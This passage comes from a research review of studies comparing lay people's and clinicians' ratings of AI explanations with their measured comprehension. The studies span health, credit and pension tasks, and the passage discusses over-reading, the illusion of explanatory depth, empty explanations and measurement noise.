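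Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the cases may have been too intuitive. People without explanations already picked the decisive fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Many participants who had seen explanations also said they found it hard to apply them to new cases, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule. A person can learn that temperature matters without learning why, and so may be unsure what to expect on a mild day.

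The size of the groups is another reason for caution. With 15 people in each, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/15) = 1.02

That is a very large effect for an explanation. The improvement in picking the decisive fact was big enough to show up anyway, but a useful improvement in prediction could easily have gone undetected.

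### Following wrong advice

The second experiment tested whether explanations help people make good decisions when the system is sometimes wrong. A different set of 45 people worked through 18 practice cases and learned after each decision whether it was correct. The system's advice was right in 12 of these cases and wrong in six. In 30 further cases, participants saw the advice with or without an explanation and chose a dose, but received no feedback.

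The system made mistakes because some of its cutoffs were slightly wrong. For example, the correct rules called for a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system's cutoff was 31. At 28 degrees, it would not raise the dose for heat. An explanation that accurately stated the system's cutoff would reveal this mistake only to participants who had learned from the practice cases that the correct cutoff was lower.

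People who saw explanations, whether rules or examples, followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw none, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar danger with an AI tool for skin diagnosis.

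The number of correct decisions did rise a little with explanations, most of all with examples, although the increase could have been chance. Even a real increase would not have shown that people had become better at spotting bad advice. Suppose a participant follows the advice in a random share *p* of the cases. The advice is right two thirds of the time, so the expected share of correct decisions is:

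p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = (1 + p) / 3

Someone who follows 60% of the advice would be right 53% of the time. If an explanation persuaded her to follow 90% of it, she would be right 63% of the time without learning anything about when the system fails. To rule this out, researchers have to score the cases with right advice separately from those with wrong advice.

Participants also rated how well they could tell whether the advice was correct. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either, so the average results agree only in that neither measure detected a benefit. Because the groups were so small, this is weak evidence that there was none. The ratings also did not reflect the clearest effect in the experiment, which was that explanations made people more compliant.

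### High scores on both measures

Ratings and performance were both high in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, a 2026 evaluation of an app that rewrites medical notes for different readers. The 54 participants rated the app's explanations 4.58 out of 5 for clarity on average and answered 98.1% of the factual questions about the scenarios correctly (583 out of 594).

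This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to make medical notes readable. It is weaker evidence on whether ratings can replace a test, because almost everyone did well on the test. The share of correct answers ranged from 94.4% to 100% across the five scenarios, so there was very little room for ratings to rise or fall with comprehension. This ceiling effect is the opposite of the floor effect that may have limited the QCancer test.

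Preferences varied more. On a five-point scale where higher scores favoured the app's explanation over the original note, the average ranged from 3.41 for a note about migraine rewritten for a teenager to 4.30 for one about post-COVID symptoms rewritten for an adult. People can evidently understand different versions while liking some more than others.

The task was also easier because a good explanation of a medical note restates facts about the patient in plain words. An explanation of a risk model has to convey how a calculation behaves, and readers usually have no everyday knowledge to check it against. High scores on both measures for medical notes therefore don't show that the measures would agree for a tool like QCancer.

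### Studies with only one of the measures

Some recent health studies can't show whether the gap exists because they lack one of the two measures. The largest is *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025). Its 4,302 online participants, fewer than a fifth of whom worked in health care, each judged whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer with an explanation listing the words behind it. For a sentence about a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, the explanation listed "normal" and "clear".

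Explanations improved the answers, mainly for sentences that people got wrong without help. When the AI was right about such a sentence, participants answered correctly 88.9% of the time with an explanation and 76.4% without one. Explanations had no reliable effect for sentences that people judged correctly without help.

These figures are for the majority vote of three people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. If the three people answered independently and the sentences were equally hard, the figures would correspond to individual success rates of about 79% and 68%. A patient reading alone therefore benefits by a similar amount, but at a lower level of accuracy.

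Genc and colleagues asked participants about their confidence, trust in AI, and knowledge of health and technology, but not how understandable the explanations were. The experiment tested whether people understood the report, not the AI. Pointing to "normal" and "clear" may help simply because it draws attention to the important words. The researchers collected the data in 2019 with a fairly simple model. A current language model could explain the whole sentence instead.

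*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) is a news report on a study of physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients). Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The proxies were more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to reach a different result. The report's summary describes satisfaction results but no test of comprehension. The finding is a reason to offer patients counterfactual explanations and then test whether they interpret them correctly.

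*Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Twente thesis, also compared doctors' and patients' preferences, using a case of low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. Patients preferred long, descriptive explanations of mechanisms, while doctors preferred brief causal ones, so designers can't assume that lay people always want the shortest explanation.

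People with medical training can also misjudge how well they understand AI output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of research with clinicians, describes a study in which clinicians' comprehension varied across six types of AI output and often differed from their own assessment of it. The review also counts 25 of 33 studies as showing a positive effect on understandability. But it combines studies that collected clarity ratings with studies that used interpretation tasks, so we can't tell from the total how often explanations improved comprehension.

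The table compares the averages from the studies that tested lay people or students on questions with right answers. "No clear difference" means no statistically significant difference.

| Study and group | Ratings | Right answers | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rago and colleagues, public | Text higher than SHAP charts | Top feature: mostly right. Meaning of the numbers: near chance, no clear difference between methods | No, for the meaning of the numbers |
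| Rago and colleagues, medical students | Occlusion-1 higher than SHAP | Meaning of the numbers: above chance only for Occlusion-1, no clear difference between methods | Partly |
| Van der Waa and colleagues, first experiment | Rules higher than no explanation | Decisive fact: rules best. Predicting advice: no clear difference | Yes for the decisive fact, not for prediction |
| Van der Waa and colleagues, second experiment | No clear difference | Correct decisions: no clear difference | Yes, but the groups were small |
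| *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* | Clarity 4.58 out of 5 | 98.1% correct | Both high, with little variation to compare |
| Genc and colleagues | No rating of understandability | Higher with explanations | Unknown |

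## Do the people who feel they understand also perform better?

Most of the comparisons so far have been between averages. In the heart disease and QCancer experiments, an explanation's average understandability rating was a poor guide to how well people performed with it. These averages don't show whether, among people who read the same explanation, those who feel they understand it perform better than those who don't.

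### Averages and individuals

Suppose researchers in Leeds and York each test a chart and a text, with four readers for each. Every reader rates their own understanding from 1 to 5 and then answers ten questions. These results are invented:

| City | Explanation | The four ratings | The same readers' scores | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Chart | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
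| Leeds | Text | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| York | Chart | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 4.5 | 7 |
| York | Text | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

In Leeds, the chart and the text get the same average rating, although people score far better with the chart. Within each group of readers, however, each extra rating point is associated with one more correct answer. In York, the better explanation gets a higher average rating, but a reader's rating doesn't predict their score. The chart readers who gave a 4 scored 6 and 8, as did those who gave a 5.

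A hospital can use average understandability ratings to choose between two explanations if the higher-rated explanation also leads to better performance. But a nurse who wants to know which patients need more help needs each patient's rating to predict how well that patient performs. Evidence for one of these relationships doesn't establish the other.

Researchers can also accidentally produce a misleading correlation between rating and score by pooling readers who saw different explanations. If the York team pools all eight readers, the correlation is 0.80, although it is zero among the chart readers and zero among the text readers. The pooled correlation arises only because the chart raised both the average rating and the average score. In Leeds, pooling turns a perfect correlation into one of 0.49. It is safer to calculate the correlation separately for each explanation.

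The restaurant review study by Schuff and colleagues had fairly similar results to the Leeds study. Its 200 participants tried to predict a computer system's output for each review. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the system was, but not how often they predicted it correctly. Still, people who found the system more predictable tended to predict it better, while those who trusted it more tended to predict it less well.

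The link between felt understanding and performance may not be very robust. In the researchers' statistical models, felt predictability helped to predict correctness, but not the reverse. A simple correlation is the same in both directions, so the difference probably comes from the other variables in the models.

### Explanations that were wrong on purpose

Baer and colleagues studied how accurate an explanation has to be to help people. In their curve-prediction experiment, described earlier, the peak or valley that determined the class covered only 30 of the curve's 200 points. The rest of the curve varied randomly and had its own peaks and valleys, so people needed the highlighting to know where to look.

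The researchers randomly assigned each person to see highlighting at one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the highlighting was centred on the deciding stretch. For the other groups, they slid it sideways until it overlapped that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The highlighting looked much the same in every group, so nobody could tell from its appearance how correct it was.

The task was synthetic, with no medical content and no real AI. The researchers generated both the curves and the AI's supposed decisions, because they could not have known exactly what a correct explanation was if they had used a real model.

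| Correctness of explanation | People | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.63 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.54 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.53 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the drop from 100% to 85% could have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 2.

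These averages don't show how unevenly people performed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many of the others did little better than guess. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Poorer explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the curves well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

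After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Average ratings tended to rise with performance, as in York. With fully correct explanations, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. But hardly anyone in the 55% correctness group could predict the AI, even though more than a third felt they understood it.

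The ratings were a poor guide to how accurate each person was. Averaged over the four groups, answers to the five statements correlated at 0.65 to 0.83 with each other, but at most 0.24 with accuracy. If ratings and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of people with above-average ratings also have above-average accuracy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

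With fully correct explanations, the correlations between ratings and accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups they were mostly close to zero, a difference that can't be seen in the average of the four groups. This is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because patients usually can't check whether an explanation is correct. A researcher who has only their ratings can't check either, and so doesn't know whether the ratings are any guide to accuracy.

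Baer and colleagues also divided the 100% group by performance. Ratings rose slightly with accuracy among the 23 people who predicted well (correlations of 0.21 to 0.33) but not among the other 28 (−0.15 to 0.10). Ratings that were least informative about the people who most needed help would have a serious drawback. However, dividing people by score reduces the variation within each half, which by itself lowers the correlations, and both halves are small.

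Who performs better also depends on whether people are tested on predicting curves or on describing the pattern. Of the 23 strong predictors, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the experiment included the curve's overall trend and the position of the highlighting. Some strong predictors may have learned what to do without being able to put it into words. Conversely, at 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. If someone who did well on only one test gave a high rating, it would match their result on that test but not the other.

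### Patients who feel informed

Long before patients began to see AI predictions, health researchers were comparing how informed people felt with how much they actually knew. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) reports on the DECISIONS survey, a telephone survey of 2,575 US adults aged 40 and over conducted in 2006 and 2007. All had made at least one of nine common medical decisions in the previous two years, such as whether to take medicine for high cholesterol, be screened for prostate cancer or have a knee replaced.

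Participants rated how informed they felt from 0 to 10 and answered four or five factual questions about their decision. One question was "Of every 100 men, about how many die of prostate cancer?" (quoted in Sansom, 2010, *Patients' healthcare-related decisions*).

When rating how well informed they felt, 36% of the participants gave themselves 10 out of 10, and those who knew more were no more likely to do so. The table shows the odds ratios for the relation between knowledge and feeling extremely well informed. A ratio of 1 means no relation, and a ratio below 1 means that people who knew more were less likely to feel this way.

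| Type of decision | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 0.63 to 1.42 |
| Cancer screening | 0.58 | 0.33 to 1.02 |
| Medication | 0.99 | 0.54 to 1.83 |
| Surgery | 3.07 | 0.90 to 10.54 |

None of these results is significant at the usual threshold, and the interval for surgery is very wide. The evidence for a difference between screening and surgery is stronger. A rough comparison of their intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02, although they are the two extremes of three results. The overall figure may therefore combine decisions where people who felt informed performed better with decisions where they performed worse.

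*How does feeling informed relate to actually being informed?* (Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008), an earlier conference abstract on the survey, reports that 48% of patients overestimated their knowledge, 31% judged it accurately and 21% underestimated it. Patients who trusted their doctor completely had 2.6 times the odds of feeling informed, and patients with a college degree had about half the odds of those who had not finished high school. A rating of how informed someone feels may therefore partly measure trust in the doctor. One weakness of the survey is that patients may have known more when they made the decision and forgotten it since.

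A recent trial measured both things much closer to the decision. *Impact of a web-based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) studied 573 patients at ten US clinics. All the clinics began with usual care and switched, at randomly chosen times, to sending patients a website about their surgical options.

Patients in the website group felt more informed, averaging 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 under usual care. They scored 69.6% on the knowledge test, compared with 66.1% under usual care, but this difference was not significant. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the effect on knowledge runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of 11, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile improvement. Only 44% of the website group looked at the website. Patients also gave their ratings before seeing the surgeon but took the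 knowledge test afterwards, when the surgeon might already have filled gaps in both groups' knowledge.

Schumacher and colleagues note, however, that most studies of breast cancer decision aids have found gains in knowledge. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* cites a combined analysis of 16 studies in which decision aids of various kinds reduced the feeling of being uninformed by 7 points out of 100. Good information can evidently improve both how informed patients feel and how much they know.

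The trial's results by patient group are more worrying. Patients without a college degree scored about 6 points lower on knowledge than those with one, after adjustment for age, race and other factors, but did not feel less informed. Black patients scored about 8 points lower than White patients and, if anything, felt more informed. If a clinic offered extra help only to patients who said they felt uninformed, it could easily miss many of those who knew least.

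### Judging one's own reading

Psychologists have extensively studied how well people judge their understanding of a text. In a typical study, students read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. The researchers check whether each student scores higher on the texts she rated higher. This compares one reader's results across texts, which is different from testing whether confident readers outscore less confident ones.

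The usual measure is the gamma correlation, which works like Kendall's tau but ignores ties. Suppose Ruth reads four health leaflets, which make six pairs. In four pairs, she scores higher on the leaflet she rated higher, and in the other two, she scores lower on it. Her gamma is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Real readers do worse than this on average. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined many studies in *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* and found an average gamma of 0.18, according to Chadwick (2023) in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information*. At that value, the text a reader rates higher is the one she understood better in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. An earlier meta-analysis that Chadwick cites found an average correlation of 0.24.

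Most of that research used educational texts and tested people's memory of them. Chadwick was interested in the volunteer panels that British hospitals ask to review draft patient leaflets, and let participants look back at the text while they answered. *Accuracy of Metacomprehension Judgements on Health-Related Texts*, by Chadwick, Davies and Costain, reports that in one of the three studies, 175 people rated ten health texts and answered four multiple-choice questions on each. Another study had 225 people and 13 texts.

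In all three studies, people who rated a text higher were slightly more likely to answer questions about it correctly. Reading ability and knowledge of health predicted correct answers better than the ratings did. Opinions of how well written or patient-friendly a text was were not reliably related to comprehension, although hospitals often ask their panels about these qualities. Chadwick concludes that a low rating is a good reason to revise a leaflet, but that a high one doesn't show that patients will understand the parts that matter. Few participants had low reading ability, so weaker readers' ratings could be even less accurate.

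Earlier studies reported that some people judge their understanding almost perfectly, while others give higher ratings to the texts they understand less. Chadwick found much less variation between people and suspects that the extremes were mostly noise, because a typical study has only about five texts per person. The heart disease experiment also had five explanations per person, which is enough to estimate an average over 49 people but not to identify which of them are good judges of their own understanding.

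### How noise weakens a correlation

Ratings and tests are both imprecise. A person might choose 3 today and 4 tomorrow, or get a question right by luck. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences instead of chance. Imprecision makes the correlation between two measures smaller than the correlation between the things they measure, an effect called attenuation:

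observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of test)

Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the test 0.5. Even if felt and actual understanding were perfectly correlated, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.55, the square root of 0.6 × 0.5. If the true correlation were 0.5, they would expect about 0.27, and an observed correlation of 0.24 would imply a true one of about 0.44. A single rating and a test of four or five questions, as in the DECISIONS survey, could easily be this unreliable, so a weak correlation between them doesn't prove that felt and actual understanding are unrelated.

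Attenuation also helps to explain the results of Baer and colleagues. For a test with right and wrong answers, a standard estimate of reliability is the Kuder–Richardson formula 21:

reliability = k / (k − 1) × (1 − M(k − M) / (k × s²))

Here k is the number of questions, M is the average number answered correctly, and s is the standard deviation of that number. The subtracted fraction is roughly the share of the variation that luck would produce if everyone were equally able. With fully correct explanations, people got an average of 13.8 out of 20 curves right, with a standard deviation of 4.74, which gives a reliability of 0.85.

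The table applies the formula to all four groups. The last column shows the correlation to expect in each group if ratings were really as good a guide as in the 100% group and only the test's reliability differed.

| Correctness of explanation | Estimated reliability of the test | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.28 to 0.43 (observed) |
| 85% | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
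| 55% | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.21 |

At 70% and 55%, most people were close to guessing, so their scores differed mostly by luck, which no rating could predict. Correlations in groups of about 50 people also have a margin of error of nearly ±0.3. The near-zero correlations in these two groups are therefore weak evidence that incorrect explanations make ratings less informative. The result at 85% is harder to attribute to an unreliable test, but with 51 people it could also be due to chance.

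However, noise only partly explains the low correlations between ratings and performance. In the 100% group, the test was fairly reliable, and the high correlations between the five statements suggest that the ratings were too, at perhaps 0.74. With these reliabilities, the correlation could have been as high as 0.79, but the highest observed was 0.43. Correcting for attenuation raises this to about 0.54, which is still only moderate.

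Reading studies are noisy partly because they ask people to rate their understanding of a whole text and then test them on a few details. In the third study, Chadwick also had participants rate their understanding of the particular details that the questions covered. These ratings predicted their answers somewhat better, but still only weakly, so the mismatch between rating and test probably doesn't fully explain the weak link.

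The correction also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it depends heavily on the measures' reliabilities, which most studies of explanations don't report. It is useful for the theoretical question of whether people have some real sense of how well they understand. But a nurse who wants to know which patients need help has only their noisy ratings, so the uncorrected correlation is more relevant to her.

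Attenuation from unreliable ratings could hide a relation between individual ratings and errors in the heart disease experiment, but it doesn't explain well why the two global explanations had such similar average ratings and such different omission rates. Random errors in individual ratings largely cancel out over a group. They make a real difference between two explanations harder to detect, but they don't push the average rating towards either one.

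## Why do ratings and correct answers come apart?

Whatever caused the mismatch between ratings and errors in the heart disease experiment must have hidden the difference between explanations, either by raising ratings most for the explanations people misread or by leaving ratings unchanged when people made mistakes. General overconfidence doesn't explain the mismatch any better than noisy measurement does, because if everyone's ratings were one point too high, the better explanation would still be rated higher.

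Ratings and correct answers may diverge for seven main reasons. Experiments with health explanations directly support two of them: ratings and tests measure different things, and people read more into an explanation than it contains. The best experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth and on empty explanations were about loans and pensions. An experiment with medical data shows that obscure terms affect which explanation people prefer, but not whether they make more mistakes. The effects of length, of prior beliefs and of "even if" clauses on readers of health explanations are still largely conjecture.

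### The rating and the task ask different questions

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who seem overconfident may be answering an easier question than the one they were asked. It gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. That person wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a patient asked whether she understands the model may instead rate how clear the text was.

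*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* provides the best evidence from health. In its chronic disease experiment, Xuan and colleagues had people judge one statement that each explanation covered and one that it left out. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The patient data consisted of seven measurements, including glucose, insulin and BMI.

| Explanation | What it shows | Right about what it covers | Right about what it leaves out |
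|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | A ranking of the features for the whole model | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would give one patient a different result | 53% | 39% |
| Full model | The tree or equation itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the odds in Xuan and colleagues' statistical model. Participants also rated how easy each explanation was to understand, and rated the decision surface and the feature importance chart easier than the other two. These ratings fit the results for questions about what the explanations covered (the table's third column) well, but fit those for questions about what they left out (the last column) badly. Whether ratings seem a decent guide to comprehension therefore depends on which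 kind of question a researcher asks.

The gap sometimes remains even when the rating and the test are about the same thing, so different questions don't fully explain it. In the restaurant review study by Schuff and colleagues, both were about predicting the system's output, but explanations changed how predictable people found the system without changing how well they predicted it.

### Easy explanations invite over-reading

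A patient looking at a decision surface for her glucose and BMI can see whether raising her glucose to 135 would change her prediction from low to high risk, but not whether glucose and BMI are the two most influential of the seven features. Xuan and colleagues had picked the two features at random from those the model used. Yet about three quarters of participants answered "true" or "false" to a statement of this kind, when the correct answer was "cannot infer". Random guessing among the three options would have produced this error two thirds of the time.

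Users could easily rate an explanation highly but answer questions about it incorrectly because they read too much into it. For example, a user might believe that a chart shows which features matter most, in addition to what it actually shows. This belief gives her more reason to call the chart clear and informative, but it also lowers her score when she has to select the correct features.

Participants who were more confident were not always more likely to be correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 72 for statements about what the explanation covered and 67 for statements about what it left out. When the explanation covered the information, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not, with all four explanations. When it left the information out, participants who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who correctly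 chose "cannot infer". This reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and the full model, but not for the other two explanations. The answer options may partly explain it, because "cannot infer" is close to "I don't know" and people who feel unsure may be more likely to choose it.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that lay people over-read explanations of health predictions. It gives weaker evidence for Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that people over-read easier explanations more. For information that an explanation left out, only the counterfactual explanation was over-read significantly more than the full model. The decision surface and the feature importance chart did not differ significantly from the full model, even though people found them much easier to understand.

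A hard explanation can also make people look more careful than they are. Someone who is confused by a counterfactual and answers "cannot infer" to both statements gets the first wrong and the second right. Xuan and colleagues checked whether people used this answer as a default, and found that the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times in eight questions, compared with 1.88). This result makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out for a particular explanation. The people who best understood what the explanations covered also didn't do significantly worse on what the explanations left out, so comprehension itself doesn't seem to cause over-reading.

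Over-reading explains much less of the gap in the heart disease experiment. People who read too much into an explanation would be expected to tick features it never mentioned, but most errors in this experiment came from missing relevant features.

### Can a chatbot correct the misreading?

If over-reading causes part of the gap, correcting it should bring people's answers closer to their ratings. In *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), Xuan and colleagues tried several corrections with their AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit.

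Giving people more information did not always correct their misreadings. In one set of interviews, nine people first saw three explanations separately and then all three together, so the page contained an answer to every question. Many still kept their earlier misreadings. One participant had wrongly used a set of curves to work out which features mattered most, and took a feature importance chart that seemed to agree as confirmation that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that answered each question by showing a suitable explanation also left many misreadings in place, because it never told people what was wrong with their reading of the first explanation.

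The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. Suppose Ruth has a SHAP chart and asks what would happen if her blood pressure rose. A medical version of the chatbot could tell her that the chart shows how much each factor contributed to her current prediction, not the effect of a change, and then show her a curve of her predicted risk at different blood pressures.

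In an online experiment, 316 people saw either a chart of each feature's contribution to one applicant's score or curves showing how that score would change as one feature varied. A third had only the explanation, another third could also question a limited chatbot that explained what the explanation couldn't show, and the rest had the full chatbot. Those with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with the explanation but without the chatbot, and the right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

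| Questions | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart, can't tell | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, can't tell | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Contribution chart, can tell | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

With the full chatbot, scores also rose on the questions the explanation could answer, by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation. This suggests that people hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" after repeatedly hearing about an explanation's limits, which would have lowered those scores. People with a chatbot also spent five or six minutes longer on the study. The extra time could explain some of their improvement, but not easily the difference between the two chatbots, because those groups took about the same time.

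The experiment shows that a tool can narrow the gap between ratings and correct answers by improving people's answers. With the curves, people who had the full chatbot were almost four times as likely to recognise what they couldn't tell. They rated the explanations as only slightly easier to understand, and the difference was not significant, but with about 53 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest rise in ratings.

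People who had used the limited chatbot with the contribution chart understood the chart better than those who had only the explanation, but they were less likely to agree that it was sufficiently detailed, because they had learned what was missing. This rating recovered with the full chatbot, which also supplied the missing information. A patient who rates an explanation as incomplete may therefore have understood it well.

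The tool has been tested only with credit decisions. Patients may need it just as much, since the explanations people were shown couldn't answer 77.5% of the questions they typed.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand how things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which people rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as how to cook pasta.

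Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion. One reason to expect it is that people confuse knowing the names of a system's parts with knowing how the parts work together. Ruth knows that the model uses smoking, age and blood pressure, so she may feel that she also knows how it combines them.

Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan applications, each with an AI's estimate of the borrower's risk of default. SHAP values appeared as red or blue shading on the features. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online on their own. After each stage, they rated their understanding on a scale where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also understanding how the features interact.

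| Average rating after | With a researcher | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the AI's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group overrated their understanding. They rated it above the midpoint before seeing any explanation and even higher afterwards, but they answered only 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

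It is less certain that the illusion of explanatory depth was the cause. If it was, ratings should fall when people try to explain the model. They did fall among the people with a researcher present, 19 of whom lowered their rating at that stage. In the online group, the fall was small and not significant. Ratings in that group fell sharply only when people saw how badly they had done, and learning that you got three out of eight questions right is an obvious reason to lower your rating. The online group also spent less time writing (6.7 minutes on average, compared with 10.9), so perhaps they did not try hard enough to discover what they didn't know.

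The illusion fits some of the health results better than others. Knowing what a SHAP percentage means requires understanding a mechanism, so we would expect people to overestimate how well they understand it, as the public may have done in the QCancer experiment. Knowing which features a text lists is closer to knowing facts, for which the illusion is smaller, so the illusion explains the omissions in the heart disease experiment less well. None of the health experiments described so far tested for the illusion directly by having people explain the model in their own words and then rate their understanding again.

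*Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports related evidence from an international survey. Over 70% of people said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63% could pick the accepted definition and explanation from three options. Just as many said they could explain climate change, but only 41% picked correctly. The gap between claimed and tested understanding was much smaller for nutrition, a familiar health topic, although recognising a good explanation is easier than giving one.

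Trust in the source might make the illusion of understanding worse in medicine. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people who believe in a source's authority may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A hospital's logo above an AI explanation could have this effect, though this is speculation.

### Does any explanation satisfy people?

People may also be satisfied with anything that looks like an explanation. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would put up with a small inconvenience when given a reason that contained no real information. Researchers call such explanations "placebic".

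*Beyond Satisfaction* (December 2025) tested the idea by asking 189 Americans to choose the best age for different people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. The right answer depended on each person's lifespan, benefit level and marital status. Participants practised on ten cases and then did ten more without help, earning a bonus for accuracy. During practice, a third of them received no explanations. Another third received empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest received useful ones. For the same case, the useful explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

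| Group | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 |
| Useful explanations | 2.52 |

People who had useful explanations did significantly better than those who had empty ones, who did no better than people without explanations. People with useful explanations also earned significantly higher bonuses than people without explanations, although the difference in average error between these two groups could have been due to chance.

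People were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. An equivalence test indicated that any difference was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). A designer who relied on this rating would have had no reason to replace the empty explanations.

But the experiment doesn't show that having any explanation at all satisfies people. The practice section was the only part that all three groups rated, and satisfaction with it did not differ significantly between people given empty explanations and people given none (p = 0.61). The researchers had predicted a difference and suggest that other features of the practice section may have been satisfying enough already.

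The result also depends on which rating is used, which again suggests that the wording of the question matters. The satisfaction rating, which included statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", was almost unrelated to people's errors in the test (a correlation of −0.07). Ratings of how much the explanations had helped (−0.32) and how well the practice had prepared people for the test (−0.39) were moderately related to errors, with higher ratings going with fewer errors. However, participants gave these ratings after seeing the right answers and their bonuses. Those who had done well could infer that the practice had helped. Patients reading about their own risk don't usually get this feedback, so their ratings may be less accurate.

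The closest evidence from health is about trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes a study by Eiband and colleagues in which a system recommended healthy choices. Empty explanations raised people's trust as much as real ones did. Other research it cites is more mixed. In a study by Liu, for instance, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. It is still unknown whether patients would rate an empty explanation of a medical prediction as understandable.

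### More text, more to misread

A long explanation might feel thorough because it is long, while giving people more to overlook. Sivaprasad and colleagues thought something like this happened in the heart disease experiment, where many participants preferred the global explanations without fully understanding them.

The second half of this idea is plausible, since people missed a larger share of the features in the global explanations than in local explanations of the same difficulty. The first half has little support, because on average people did not rate the global explanations as significantly more complete. Sivaprasad and colleagues also cite Narayanan and colleagues, who found that more complex rules in a clinical setting made people slower and less satisfied.

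Of the four explanations in the chronic disease study, only the full model contained everything needed to work out any prediction. Xuan and colleagues report that people nevertheless found it less adequate in detail than the decision surface or the feature importance chart. They suggest that people couldn't use the details because the explanation was too complex. This result and the ratings of the limited chatbot suggest that an explanation feels complete when readers can follow it and don't notice anything missing, largely regardless of its length.

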